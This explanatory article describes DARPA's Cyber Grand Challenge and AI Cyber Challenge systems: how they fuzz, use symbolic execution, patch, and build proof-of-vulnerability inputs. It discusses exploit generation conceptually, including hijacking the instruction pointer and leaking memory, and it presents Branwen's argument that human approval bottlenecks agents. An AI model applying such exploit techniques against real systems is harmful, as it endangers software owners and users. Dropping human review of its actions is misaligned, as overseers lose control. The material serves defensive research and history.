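# Autonomous Cyber Reasoning Systems from the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

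## What is a cyber reasoning system, and what would make one an agent?

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is software that finds security flaws in other programs, proves that the flaws are real and repairs them, with no human intervention while it runs. Security specialists have long done this work by hand with the help of tools. A CRS combines those tools and makes the decisions that a specialist would make between steps. The best-documented examples come from two contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ended in 2016 and 2025. Those systems ran unaided for hours or days, so they offer evidence about how much of a difficult job a fixed procedure can do and how much needs a system that chooses its own aims and methods.

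### One bug, from discovery to repair

In an invented but typical case, a program opens image files. Each file begins with a four-byte marker that identifies the variant of the format, then a two-byte number that gives the length of the picture's title, then the title. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory (a buffer) for the title, and the code copies in as many bytes as the length field specifies. This works for a 40-byte title, but if the field says 500, the copy runs 436 bytes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of vulnerability, which is a mistake that an outsider could use to make the program do something its owner does not want.

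Fuzzing is the simplest way to find it. A fuzzer runs the program on many mutated inputs, keeps those that reach new code, and mutates them again. It needs a starting file to mutate, called the seed, and usually a harness, a small program that feeds input straight to the parsing code without starting the rest of the application each time. In the example, a random change to the length field would almost certainly trigger the bug, since only 65 of the 65,536 values that two bytes can hold are safe. But if the faulty copy happens only for one rare variant of the format, and no seed belongs to that variant, a blind guess at the variant's four-byte marker succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

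Symbolic execution copes better with that obstacle. It treats the bytes of the file as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the code (the marker equals this value, the length exceeds 64) and passes them to a solver, which returns a file that meets them all. But thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion paths, so the method becomes very slow on large programs. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes combining symbolic execution with fuzzing. Symbolic execution would often reach a promising part of the code, and a fuzzer would continue from there.

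An overflow does not always crash the program. If the file declares a length of 65, one byte lands outside the buffer, and the program may keep running. A sanitizer is code that a compiler adds to the program to detect particular kinds of error, such as a write outside a buffer, and stop the run when one occurs. The file that causes the crash or triggers the sanitizer is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and anyone can run the program on it again to reproduce the failure.

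A PoV can do much less than an exploit, which is an input that lets an attacker use the flaw, for instance by overwriting the address from which the program takes its next instruction. Brumley describes how Mayhem, a system that began at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings, and produced an exploit that opened a command shell with full administrator rights.

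A system repairs a flaw with a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. In this example, the natural patch compares the declared length with 64 and rejects anything larger. A worse patch, such as one that refuses every file with a title, would also stop the crash. The system therefore has to replay the PoV to see whether the flaw is gone and run regression tests to check that ordinary files still open as they did before. Mayhem generated its own regression tests as soon as it received a program. It replayed them against each candidate patch, measured any loss of speed, and then decided whether to install the patch.

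Language-model agents have become available as a new kind of component since 2016. A language-model agent is a language model in a loop that chooses its next tool call from the results of earlier ones. Given the image program, such an agent might read the parsing code, notice the missing comparison, write a script that builds a bad file, run it, read the sanitizer's report and draft the patch. A language model can also do just one of those jobs inside a fixed pipeline, where programmers have coded the order of steps in advance.

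### The two contests

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than 100 US entrants registered. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For almost ten hours their machines attacked and defended custom-written programs on DECREE, a simplified operating system, while an air gap prevented their makers from helping. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) lists Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, in first place ($2 million), Xandra, from the team TECHx, in second ($1 million), and Mechanical Phish, from the team Shellphish, in third ($750,000). The judges had not yet verified the results that evening, but Mayhem's win stood.

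The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the US health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software written in C and Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest, report that 42 teams competed in the semifinal and seven in the final. Each finalist's system ran unattended for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*. Team Atlanta won $4 million with its system Atlantis, the New York firm Trail of Bits won $3 million with Buttercup, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million with RoboDuck. Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted.

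### Why "no human help" settles little

Both finals barred people from touching the machines, but running unattended does not by itself make a machine an agent. The rule did not specify how each machine should select its next step.

The ban on human help left room for very different designs among the 2025 finalists. According to Zhang and colleagues, the designers of Buttercup broke the work into well-defined subtasks in a set order and used language models only where older tools fell short. Theori took the opposite approach with RoboDuck, letting language models operate on their own as far as possible. Buttercup still relied on a good deal of human judgement, which its designers had built into the code before the contest began.

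Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a definition from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in which a tool calculates the best action and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. This helps only a little, because a thermostat more or less calculates and carries out an action, and few people would call it an agent in any sense that matters. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), accepts that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents. If so, it seems better to ask how much goal-directed autonomy a system has, meaning the degree to which it chooses its own subgoals, steps, resources and stopping point in pursuit of an outcome. Five tests divide this question into parts.

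1. Who sets the goal? Someone outside may fix it ("find and patch the flaws in this program"), or the system may add goals of its own. Subgoals count: a system that decides it first needs a better debugger has set itself one.
2. Who chooses the next step? Programmers may have written the order beforehand, or the system may choose in the light of what it has just found.
3. What may the system touch? This covers files, tools, networks, accounts and money.
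4. How long does it pursue an aim? The answer can be one short run, several days, or without any limit.
5. What makes it stop? It may be a finished result, an empty budget, a person, or the system's own judgement that it is done.

The last three tests draw on Drexler, who describes services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A bounded service, in that sense, performs a specified task with limited resources and permissions, delivers a result, and stops. Three familiar machines illustrate the tests.

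| Test | Thermostat | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The occupant, as a temperature | The programmer, as code to translate | The user, in a few sentences; the agent picks subgoals |
| Who chooses the next step? | A fixed rule | A fixed order of stages, with some searching inside them | The language model, after each result |
| What may it touch? | One switch | Source files and the finished program | Whatever files, commands and network access the user allows |
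| How long does it run? | Indefinitely | Usually seconds or minutes | Minutes to a day or more |
| What makes it stop? | Someone turns it off | A finished program or an error | The model's judgement, a spending limit or the user |

The thermostat runs for years with no stopping point, which would be alarming in a system that controlled more than one switch. A compiler rearranges programs in ways that few people could manage by hand, yet it has almost no goal-directed autonomy, so the difficulty of a system's work is a poor guide to its autonomy. The coding agent's autonomy depends partly on its user. If the user runs it on a sealed copy of the code with a ten-dollar limit, it can choose its own steps, but its reach, running time and spending are all limited.

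### Drexler's case for bounded services

Researchers disagree about how much of that freedom the work requires. Drexler rejected a common picture of advanced AI as a single mind-like agent with its own goals. He argued that people value an AI system for the jobs it does, such as translating a page or designing a spacecraft, and that each job has an end because the client wants a result without undue cost or delay.

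The next step takes large jobs apart. Drexler's worked case is engineering design. One component turns a client's wishes into a specification, another generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them, and a shared library stores the results for later use. No component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world towards some state. (A CRS that fuzzes, proves, patches and tests has much the same shape.)

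Drexler argues that high capability does not change this, because a very capable system can still have a small goal. Gathering extra resources or guarding against shutdown is wasteful for a small goal, and developers who optimise a system for speed and cost will tend to remove such behaviour. When clients need something new, another service can develop it, so nobody needs one agent that has every skill. Drexler concludes that open-ended, self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value". Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, similarly describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

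Drexler partly accepts the worry that competition will push people to hand control to machines. Missile defence and fast financial trading favour machine control because people are too slow. But in strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make excellent decisions could equally well offer people excellent options. Under that division, a CRS would choose which input to try next, and a person would choose which software to examine and whether to ship the patch.

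A coding agent with a budget and a sealed workspace does not contradict the claim, because Drexler's services include stable, task-focused agents. Drexler also warns that services working closely together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A sceptic can also argue that dividing the system into services only moves the problem, since one component, perhaps the patch writer, may need so much general ability that it amounts to an agent even if it is called a service.

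Evidence from security work would support Drexler's view if systems with a fixed order of steps, narrow permissions and hard spending limits found and repaired about as many flaws as less constrained ones, and if better components explained most of the progress from one contest to the next. It would also support his view if people could keep making the decisions about targets and releases without leaving software exposed for longer.

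### Branwen's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two arguments, one from economics and one from intelligence. The economic argument is partly that customers want outcomes, and use things like driving directions only to get them. A person who has to approve each action is also a bottleneck. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving everything else can at most double the speed. The person holds the machine back more as it improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players once added a good deal by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes.

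The same arithmetic applies to fixing bugs. The 2025 finalists submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA. If a maintainer then takes a day to review a patch, producing it instantly would shorten the total wait by only about 3 per cent, so the pressure to save time would fall on the review.

Branwen's second argument is that data, experiments and computing steps differ in how much they teach, so a system that can choose among them can learn more from fewer of them. Researchers who examine a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict moves from human games, and became superhuman only after it had played against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always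 decline to act, in which case it is a tool.

Branwen says that proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also does not account for cost. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train, which might be the deciding factor for a defender with a fixed budget.

This view would gain support if, with the same models and budget, systems that choose their own steps found flaws that fixed pipelines miss, and if their advantage grew as the targets got harder. It would also gain support if defenders stopped requiring human approval of patches because attackers no longer wait for human approval of their own actions.

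The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. A fuzzer that keeps the inputs that reach new code is already choosing its experiments, which is the kind of choice Branwen has in mind, and it does so within what Drexler would call a service. They disagree mainly about whether letting a system choose its next step creates pressure to let it choose its goals, its reach, how long it runs and when it stops. Contest placings are weak evidence on that question. Buttercup, which used set workflows, finished one place above the more agentic RoboDuck, and both finished behind Atlantis, which ran many independent techniques side by side. But the teams also differed in expertise, resources and choice of models, and any of those could account for a gap of one place.

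## How did a simplified operating system let machines compete alone in 2016?

Mayhem had existed for years as a research system before the Cyber Grand Challenge, while some entrants began with nothing. But no team's existing tools would run unchanged on DECREE (the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), the operating system DARPA wrote for the contest. Developers of Mayhem told Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, that DARPA wanted a level field and wanted to compare search methods rather than each team's willingness to work through the quirks of Linux.

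DARPA (2014) released DECREE, an open-source extension of Linux that was incompatible with any other software. This made it safe for research, because an attack built for a DECREE program would do nothing to an ordinary computer.

### Seven system calls

A program must ask the operating system to read from a network or obtain more memory, and each kind of request is a system call. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE had only seven. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) matches those seven with familiar functions from ordinary systems.

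| DECREE call | What it does | Rough Linux equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | Ends the program | exit |
| transmit | Sends bytes out | send |
| receive | Takes bytes in | recv |
| fdwait | Waits until a connection is ready to read or write | select |
| allocate | Obtains more memory | mmap |
| deallocate | Gives memory back | munmap |
| random | Supplies random bytes | getrandom |

DECREE programs had no file system and no threads. According to *CGCABI*, Legitimate Business Syndicate's interface specification, they also received no command-line arguments or environment settings and could not rely on the processor's clock instructions. All of them ran on 32-bit x86 processors. Developers wrote them in C or C++, could not add assembly code by hand, and compiled them all with clang, so the analysis tools had to handle only one instruction set and the output of one compiler.

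The short list of calls mattered most for symbolic execution. Whenever a program makes a system call, a symbolic execution tool must model every possible result. On Linux, opening a file may succeed or fail, and the file may contain anything, so the number of possible paths multiplies. If the model is wrong, the tool reports crashes that cannot happen or misses real ones. Trail of Bits, which entered the system Cyberdyne, ran into both errors even with seven calls. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, explain that KLEE, an open-source symbolic execution tool, kept its imitation of the operating system in the same memory as the program under analysis, so the two could interfere. The firm eventually dropped KLEE.

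Programs had no files or settings to read, so nearly everything an outsider could influence arrived through the receive call. A tool could treat those bytes as unknown and most other data as fixed.

Threads also make bugs harder to find, because two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. Some DECREE challenges consisted of several programs that exchanged messages, but Cyberdyne's fuzzer could handle these by running one program at a time and switching between them only at system calls.

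Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016) compares a DECREE program to a mathematical function, because the same starting conditions and input always produce the same instructions and memory accesses. An input that crashed a program once would therefore usually crash it again. The random call was a partial exception, because a program could generate a random number and require whoever connected to repeat it, which a fixed input could not do. This predictability also suited fast fuzzing. Cyberdyne's fuzzer simulated all input and output in memory and started from a saved snapshot to skip each program's set-up code. One copy typically ran about a million mutated inputs an hour.

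A signal is a message from the operating system that interrupts a program, for example after an illegal memory access. On Linux, a program can catch that signal and carry on or exit quietly, so a tool has to model another possible path. DECREE killed the program instead. In slides presented at the DEF CON hacker conference, Shellphish (2016) pointed out that this also ruled out a simple "patch" that caught every crash and exited, which would have hidden the bug without fixing it.

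DECREE also made attacks easier. Its stack, the region of memory that holds a function's temporary data, started at a fixed address, and the processor would execute code placed there. Most modern systems randomize the stack's starting address and block code from running there.

### Small system, difficult programs

The programs could still be difficult despite these simplifications. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* contains 250 programs from the contest's two stages, each a network service with at least one planted memory flaw. DARPA had asked the developers for programs ranging from challenging to beyond the state of the art.

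One program, by the company Cromulence, recreated a well-known Windows flaw in which merely viewing a folder could run an attacker's code. DECREE had no files, so Cromulence wrote a small file system, a text shell and a program loader into the challenge. To reach the flaw, an attacker had to upload a specially built library file and a link with a particular name, then request a detailed listing of the folder. Cromulence rated the flaw hard to find. Mayhem's attempts failed from round 4 to round 8 of the final, then worked against two opponents in round 9, while the defences of three others held. The program contained much of the complexity that DECREE left out, but the tools could analyse it there like any other code.

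### A game that software could play

In human contests of this kind, each team usually has an account on a server, where it can replace programs, stop processes and launch attacks. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran DEF CON's human contest, wrote that teams in the machine version had no such access to the computers running their programs and could not attack one another directly. Each machine submitted everything through a single programming interface, and DARPA's referee installed the replacement programs and launched the attacks.

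A round lasted at least five minutes, with 270 seconds of testing followed by at least 30 for scoring. The interface listed the programs then in play, never more than 30 at once. For each one, a machine could submit a patched version of its own copy, a PoV to use against its opponents' copies, or rules for filtering network traffic. The referee ran a PoV in the following round and mixed it in with up to 1,050 ordinary test requests, so a defending machine had to pick the attacks out of normal traffic. A patch took effect two rounds after submission and put the program offline for the round in between. Over the whole final, 82 programs came into play. (Lincoln Laboratory counts 96 rounds, Team Shellphish 95.)

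The interface also reported which of a machine's PoVs had worked, how its own programs had crashed, how much its patches slowed them down and what every team had scored. The machine did not have to interpret screens or maintain a server. In terms of the five tests of autonomy, the scoring rules set the goal, the interface limited what a machine could touch and the schedule determined when it stopped. Each machine chose only its next step and where to use its computing time.

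Every team could download its opponents' patched programs a round before they went live. DARPA called this consensus evaluation, and it discouraged patches that worked only if opponents didn't examine them. The machines made little use of this access. Teams could add code to a patched program to crash or slow any tool that analyzed it, so Team Shellphish kept its heavier analysis for the original programs and knew of no team that did otherwise.

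DARPA offered rehearsals through a "sparring partner" that connected to each team's machine at unannounced times. Sessions lasted only about 30 minutes, too short to show how a system would behave after several hours. Several systems showed signs of overload in the final, and Mayhem stopped submitting patches and PoVs partway through. Its makers asked for a reboot. DARPA found no fault in its own equipment and refused, because a fully autonomous system had to be allowed to fail on its own.

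### A strong bug finder that failed to qualify

The qualifying event took place on 3 June 2015. Defense One's *7 advance to finals of DARPA's automated cyber challenge* (2015) reports that 28 teams took part and that each finalist received $750,000 to prepare. The machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Human contests typically set about 10 programs over 48 hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. It also reports that the teams together fixed all 590 flaws known to the organisers. No single team came close to that total, so it reflects the variety of their methods more than the quality of any one system.

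At this stage, teams scored only for programs they had successfully patched, and they did not attack or defend against each other. A team doubled its points for a program if it also supplied an input that crashed the original. It lost points if its patch broke or slowed the program, and the penalties grew faster than the loss of function or speed.

Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that its system, Cyberdyne, found verified bugs in 65 programs, the second-highest total, and successfully patched 94. Cyberdyne could patch more programs than it had found bugs in because it did not need to find a bug before patching. It translated each program into an intermediate form that compilers use, added a check to every memory access that it could not prove safe, and translated the result back. Of the 94 patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some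 and 8 no longer worked.

The extra checks and the double translation also made the programs slow. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a system to them, so Trail of Bits relied on its own measurements. Memory appeared to be the main problem, with a median overhead of 69 per cent for the firm's worst patching method, against 33 per cent for processor time. The firm therefore saved memory even though this made the programs slower. But the official figures were 28 per cent for memory and 76 per cent for processor time. Cyberdyne's self-calculated score was 106, enough for second place, but its real score of 21.36 put it ninth.

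Teams could have used the official measurements at two rehearsals, in December 2014 and April 2015, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second. During the qualifying event, its system chose patches using the wrong measurements, and nobody was able to intervene. Trail of Bits later joined Deep Red, a finalist, to help find bugs. Shellphish qualified with a prototype built in a few weeks, which by its own account crashed more than the programs it was testing.

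### Did DECREE make the contest possible?

Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. Intel's *Simics software automates Cyber Grand Challenge validation* also credits the simplified system with making the challenge feasible.

Machines could already find flaws in ordinary software before the contest. In 2014, Mayhem ran on 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for about five minutes each. Brumley reports 13,875 new bugs at an average cost of 28 cents, and 250 exploits that opened a command shell. But Mayhem did not have to repair anything in that study, and ForAllSecure had not worked on patching before DARPA's contest. Mayhem also did not have to succeed on any particular program, since it could move on to the next one.

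Cyberdyne's later use gives a better idea of how much work DECREE saved. When Trail of Bits wanted to examine Linux software, it found that adapting the software to DECREE was quicker than adapting Cyberdyne to Linux. Goodman and Dinaburg describe how the firm wrote a substitute for the standard C library that used only DECREE's seven calls. Most of the missing Linux functions just returned "success" or "not implemented", though a few, such as opening a file or reading the time, needed careful imitation. The method required source code and did not work for programs that relied on graphics or shared memory. People also had to adapt each program's build and write its harnesses.

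In August 2016 Trail of Bits used this method to audit zlib, a common compression library, for Mozilla. Cyberdyne found no memory-safety flaws, which was no surprise because experts had already examined the code closely. The result is hard to interpret because coverage was uneven. The tests ran 98.3 per cent of the lines in one file that had contained flaws before, but only 44 per cent of those in the main compression file.

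ForAllSecure took the harder route and moved Mayhem itself to Linux. In the contest, DARPA had delivered every program in a standard form. Now the company had to make Mayhem accept customers' software and replace its model of seven system calls with one that covered Linux. It could not port the whole prototype, so it started with the functions customers wanted most, which were finding defects, generating tests and checking patches.

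Mayhem's bug finding also worked well on real software. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, an engineer chose to test it on objdump, a Linux tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. Others had already fuzzed objdump's main library heavily, and reports of new bugs had slowed. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found 12 flaws that received public identifiers. Three corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code, eight could reveal the contents of memory, and one only caused a crash. Earlier, smaller experiments had found new bugs in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and in the web server sthttpd.

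But Mayhem no longer worked alone. The engineer sorted the crashes each morning, reported the distinct bugs, merged the fixes and restarted the search, while the library's maintainer wrote the patches. *The Story of Mayhem* (Mastilak, 2021) confirms that the commercial version did not patch automatically, though the prototype had done so on stage in 2016.

The complexity of Linux does not fully explain that gap. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* blamed the law rather than the technology. Customers who let a machine rewrite a supplier's program might break their licence or lose their right to support. The contest had no suppliers or licences, and a patch that broke something only lost points. Shellphish's claim therefore seems right about the complete cycle of finding, proving and patching, provided that the contest built around DECREE also gets some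 of the credit.

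## How did the 2016 systems find bugs and prove them?

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a bug finder had to produce an input that made the program fail. A list of suspicious places in the code earned nothing, so Team Shellphish saw little use in static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both produce inputs, but each fails on programs that the other handles easily, so the leading systems combined them.

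### A four-byte password

Suppose a program reads four bytes, compares them with a number written in its code, and runs a faulty function only if they match. As with the marker in the image file, a blind guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. One copy of Cyberdyne's fuzzer usually made a million tries an hour, so it would need about six months to make that many.

Fuzzers usually do better than blind guessing, but this program compares all four bytes at once. An input with three correct bytes takes the same path as an input with none, so the fuzzer doesn't save it to build on. If the program checked one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each, the fuzzer would need about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all.

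Symbolic execution gets past the comparison with a single query to the constraint solver. The only condition is that the four bytes equal the stored number, so the solver returns the password.

### Why the solver cannot do everything

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with the opposite result. A program reads 100 characters and runs a faulty function if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. A person could pass this check in seconds. A symbolic execution tool has to split its analysis at each character into one case where it is a B and one where it is not, so the number of cases doubles each time. After 100 characters there are 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, far too many for any computer to work through. This growth is called path explosion, and it can occur wherever a program examines its input piece by piece in a loop, as most programs that read a file or a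 message do.

Each path is also slow to explore. The tool simulates every instruction in software, which is much slower than running it on the processor, and the solver can take a long time on complicated conditions. Mayhem's developers had published a way to merge similar paths, but Stephens and colleagues argue that merging only delays the path explosion.

A fuzzer handles the 100 characters well because it doesn't work through every possible arrangement. Shellphish used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular free fuzzer that tracks which parts of a program run and roughly how often. AFL groups the number of times a loop repeats into ranges that begin at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and treats the first input to reach a new range as progress. It can therefore build towards the right number of Bs wherever they appear in the input.

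### How Driller combined them

Driller was the bug finder in Mechanical Phish. Its designers distinguished general input, such as a person's name, which can take many valid values, from specific input, such as a password or command name, which can take very few. Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. Driller used the fuzzer AFL to explore each compartment and a constraint solver to find input that would pass the check into the next one.

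1. AFL mutates inputs and keeps any that cause a new jump between two blocks of code or a new range of loop repetitions.
2. If AFL makes a set number of mutations without causing a new jump, Driller treats it as stuck. The number is proportional to the length of the input.
3. Driller passes the inputs that AFL kept to angr, a symbolic execution tool from the same laboratory. For each one, angr retraces the path that the input took through the program. It fixes every input byte at its actual value, so each branch can go only one way and the paths cannot multiply.
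4. At each branch, Driller checks whether the other direction would lead to a jump that AFL has not yet seen. If so, it frees the input bytes but keeps the conditions already collected along the path. The solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions and takes the new direction.
5. The new inputs join AFL's queue, and fuzzing resumes.

Suppose a program requires both the 25 Bs and the four-byte password. AFL finds an input with 25 Bs but gets stuck at the password. When angr retraces that input, it follows one path through the 100 characters instead of 2^100. The solver then returns an input that contains both the 25 Bs and the password.

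Driller also explores a short distance past each new branch, up to a set number of blocks. Without this step, AFL would often get stuck again immediately, because some checks have several parts.

One program from the qualifying event, which neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution alone had crashed, needed three rounds of solving. The program was a server that built a model of an electrical circuit from a design it received. AFL got stuck after 58 blocks of code, because the input had to include either 13980 or 809110 to select an operation. The solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon got stuck at another check. After the solver passed it, AFL found 271 more blocks, mostly code that read the design. The third round produced valid descriptions of circuit breakers, which the server accepted only if they were rated at 15 or 20 amps. AFL mutated these until one triggered the bug, a missing check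 on the input. This took about two and a quarter hours in total.

### How much did the combination add?

Stephens and colleagues compared fuzzing, symbolic execution and Driller on 126 of the qualifying event's 131 programs, leaving out five that consisted of several communicating programs. Each method had up to 24 hours per program. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller crashed 77, including every program the other two had crashed and six that neither had.

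The solver contributed to few of these results. Of the 58 programs that fuzzing could not crash, AFL stopped finding new paths in 41 and kept finding new paths but no bug in the other 17. Driller called the solver for the 41 and obtained useful new inputs for 13 programs, nine of which then crashed.

In those 13 programs, though, a few inputs from the solver made a large difference. Of all the jumps the experiment eventually recorded, the first round of fuzzing found 28 per cent, the symbolic traces found another 15 per cent, and later fuzzing that started from the solver's inputs found the remaining 57 per cent.

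The comparison slightly favours Driller, which had 64 processor cores for symbolic execution on top of the four cores per program that both it and the plain fuzzer used. More cores probably would not have got the fuzzer past a check like the four-byte password, though. The paper's other comparison is less fair. Driller's 77 crashes equalled the total of the best team in the qualifying event, but its developers acknowledge that they had extra time to refine it. In the event itself, Shellphish's hurried prototype crashed 42 programs, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018).

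The *Driller* paper describes two weaknesses that more computing time would not fix. Many programs use one shared function to compare the user's text with each command name in turn. AFL does not record which command a comparison was for, so once Driller has solved a branch inside that function for one command, it may not try again for the next. The other weakness appears when a program requires both a command and its hash, a number computed from the command's text. Almost any mutation of the command makes the hash wrong, so the program rejects the input at the first check. AFL then contributes nothing, and Driller has to rely on symbolic execution alone, which again leads to path explosion.

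In the final, Mechanical Phish also took inputs from network traffic. The referee gave each machine most of the traffic sent to its programs, including opponents' attacks. Mechanical Phish ran the recorded inputs and used those that reached new code as seeds for AFL. An opponent's attack could therefore lead Mechanical Phish to a bug it had missed.

### Mayhem started from the solver

Mayhem began as a symbolic execution system. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version that ran as two cooperating processes. One ran the target program directly on the processor and tracked which data depended on outside input. It sent only the blocks of code that handled such data to the other process, which executed them symbolically. This made the analysis about eight times as fast on average, because code that doesn't handle outside input doesn't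 need symbolic execution. A web server, for example, may run millions of such instructions before anyone can connect to it.

At each branch that depended on outside input, Mayhem used a solver to check which directions were possible. If both were, it split the analysis in two and queued the new paths. It gave high priority to paths into new code, and higher priority to paths where the input affected which memory address the program used. The highest priority went to paths where the input affected the instruction pointer, the part of the processor that holds the address of the next instruction.

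Splitting at every branch soon fills the computer's memory. Some earlier tools followed one path at a time to avoid this, but they had to restart the program for each new path. Mayhem split paths until it reached a memory limit, then saved the conditions for some of them and discarded the rest of their data. To resume a saved path, it found an input that met the conditions and ran the program at full speed to the point where it had stopped. This was two to ten times as fast as following one path at a time. The method is called hybrid symbolic execution in the Mayhem paper, but it involved no fuzzing. It also did not reduce the number of paths, so path explosion remained a problem.

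Another difficulty arises when a program uses an input byte to look something up in a table, for instance to convert a letter to lower case. Considering every address in memory would overwhelm the solver, while picking one would miss most of the possibilities. For reads, Mayhem worked out the range of addresses that the input could select and considered them all if the range was small enough. For writes, it picked a single address. Mayhem could not have produced 40 per cent of its exploits without this treatment of reads. Driller used the same compromise.

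The 2012 version of Mayhem looked for exploits as it explored a program. When outside input could influence where the program jumped next, Mayhem combined the conditions for reaching that point with the conditions for taking control there. If the solver found an input that met both, that input was a working exploit. Cha and colleagues report exploits for 29 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two previously undocumented. A person still had to specify which inputs an outsider could control, such as packets arriving at a particular network port.

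By the 2016 final, Mayhem's makers had added a fuzzer called Murphy. Defense One (2016) quotes Brumley explaining that the fuzzer and the symbolic executor shared interesting test cases through a database. Brumley writes that the team had first looked for the single best technique and learned during the contest that a combination worked better. Mayhem also searched around known crashes, on the theory that one bug often has others nearby.

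Fuzzing found 67 per cent of Mayhem's bugs in the contest, and symbolic execution found 33 per cent. Each bug is counted only under the technique that finally exposed it, so these figures understate how much the symbolic executor helped the fuzzer.

The two designs had become similar, but they used symbolic execution differently. Mechanical Phish was built around AFL and used symbolic execution to follow AFL's paths when AFL got stuck. Mayhem's symbolic executor explored its own paths. One of ForAllSecure's engineers calls it the core of the system, and the company worked on it heavily during two years of preparation. That work may explain why symbolic execution contributed more to Mayhem than the 16 crashes in the *Driller* experiment would suggest. The experiment used an engine based on Mayhem's published ideas, not Mayhem itself.

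Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 82 programs in the final, more than any other machine, and the next best exploited 11. But Mayhem was out of action for about half of the rounds, as Defense One notes, so the results cannot show which design found bugs better.

### What counted as proof

In the qualifying event, an input that crashed the target program was enough to prove a bug. In the final, a PoV was a small program that had to succeed in one of two ways.

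- A type 1 PoV had to crash the target with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the data it is working on. One of the two had to be the instruction pointer. The PoV and the referee agreed on the values when the PoV ran, and the PoV had to control at least 20 bits of each register.
- A type 2 PoV had to read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of the target's memory. The area was 4,096 bytes long, and the operating system filled it with random data.

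Type 1 showed that an attacker could redirect the program, and type 2 showed that an attacker could steal data from it. Neither was likely to succeed by luck. Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a crash that left random values in both registers would almost never match. The referee could also check either result automatically, without anyone judging how serious the bug was.

### From a crash to a PoV

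Most crashes meet neither standard. An overlong title may crash the program by overwriting the instruction pointer with whatever bytes the fuzzer generated. To make a type 1 PoV, the system has to find out which parts of the input end up in the registers and whether it can set them freely. Mechanical Phish had to determine only what the input controlled at the moment of the crash, not what mistake the programmer had made. Its PovFuzzer and Rex components worked on crashes, and a third, Colorguard, looked for leaks.

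PovFuzzer changed the crashing input one byte at a time and reran the program to see which registers changed. This was fast, but it failed if the program transformed the bytes in a complicated way, such as by multiplying them, or printed a random number and expected a reply based on it. It was a useful backup, though, because it did not depend on angr, which still had bugs.

Rex was slower but could handle more. It used angr to trace the program's run on the crashing input up to the crash, which gave a formula for each register and memory location in terms of the input. It then tried a list of techniques, each adding the conditions for one known way of gaining control or leaking data, and the solver checked whether any input could meet them all. If a crash was not useful, Rex could sometimes find an input that got past it and led to a more useful crash.

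The agreed register values were unknown until the PoV ran, so Rex built a small constraint solver into the PoV to calculate the final input at that point. The same solver handled programs that required the answer to a changing prompt. Team Shellphish gives the example of a program that prints "Solve the equation: 6329*4291" with different numbers each time. Mechanical Phish made every random number constant while searching for bugs, so the same answer always worked, but the PoV had to read the actual prompt and calculate the answer.

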